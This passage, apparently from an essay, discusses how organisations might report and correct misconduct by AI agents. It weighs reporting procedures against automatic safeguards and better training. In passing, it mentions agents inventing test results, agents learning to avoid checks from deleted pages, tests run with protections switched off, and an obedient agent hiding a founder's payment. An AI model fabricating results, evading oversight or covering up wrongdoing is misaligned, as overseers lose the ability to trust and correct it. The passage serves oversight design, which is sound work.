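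Finally, the firm tells the reporter what happened. Agent 12 may have finished its task by then, so the decision also goes into a record where later agents and human staff can see that a report led to a correction within a day. Too much detail could teach an agent how to avoid the next check, as the agents on the German wiki learned from each deleted page. The record can give the decision and its reasons without listing every test the software runs.

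People outside the firm may need their own way to use this procedure. Future residents have more to lose from lead in a garden than the firm's staff do, but they can't see the samples. The local authority could hold copies of the results and have the right to ask for a review, much as Martha's Rule lets a relative call in clinicians who did not make the original decision. This would mean more reports and some anxious calls about safe soil.

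### Better models and automatic safeguards

A critic could reply that AI companies should solve the problem at its source rather than rely on reporting systems. If an agent never invents a test result, no one needs to report it. A program that blocks a false entry at once is faster than any reviewer and, like Hurwicz's spikes in the car park, needs no guard. OpenAI plans to train its models more thoroughly against deception and unauthorised access, and to set thresholds for intervening during training. It also points out that the agents in the July tests lacked safeguards and automatic reviews that it uses in its products.

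This is a good argument for putting prevention first. Every fault prevented saves the reviewer ten minutes and spares someone a false accusation. Prevention also works when no monitor is watching. The surveying firm's procedure would be far too much work for a spelling mistake, which a spell-checker handles quite well.

But even a low failure rate can produce many failures when agents do a lot of work. If an agent breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks and a company runs 500,000 tasks a day, there will be about 50 breaches a day, and a safeguard that catches 98% of them will miss about one. The misses may also come in clusters, because copies of the same model can share a blind spot. A safeguard could work for months and then fail hundreds of times in an afternoon.

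Some tests also require switching off the safeguards. In July, OpenAI turned off protections to find out how well the models could hack without them. A company would know less about the dangers of its products without such tests, so it needs people who can watch each test and end it. People must also be able to overrule automatic safeguards quickly when they wrongly block a nurse's order for medicine or suspend the agent that handles a town's ambulance calls.

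Training an agent to obey its operator does not help when the operator is at fault. In the simulation of the failing company, an obedient agent would have hidden the founder's payment to himself. A better-trained agent might refuse to hide it, but the money would still be gone. The agent would need to tell someone who could recover the money, and that person would need a reason to believe an AI model over the founder.
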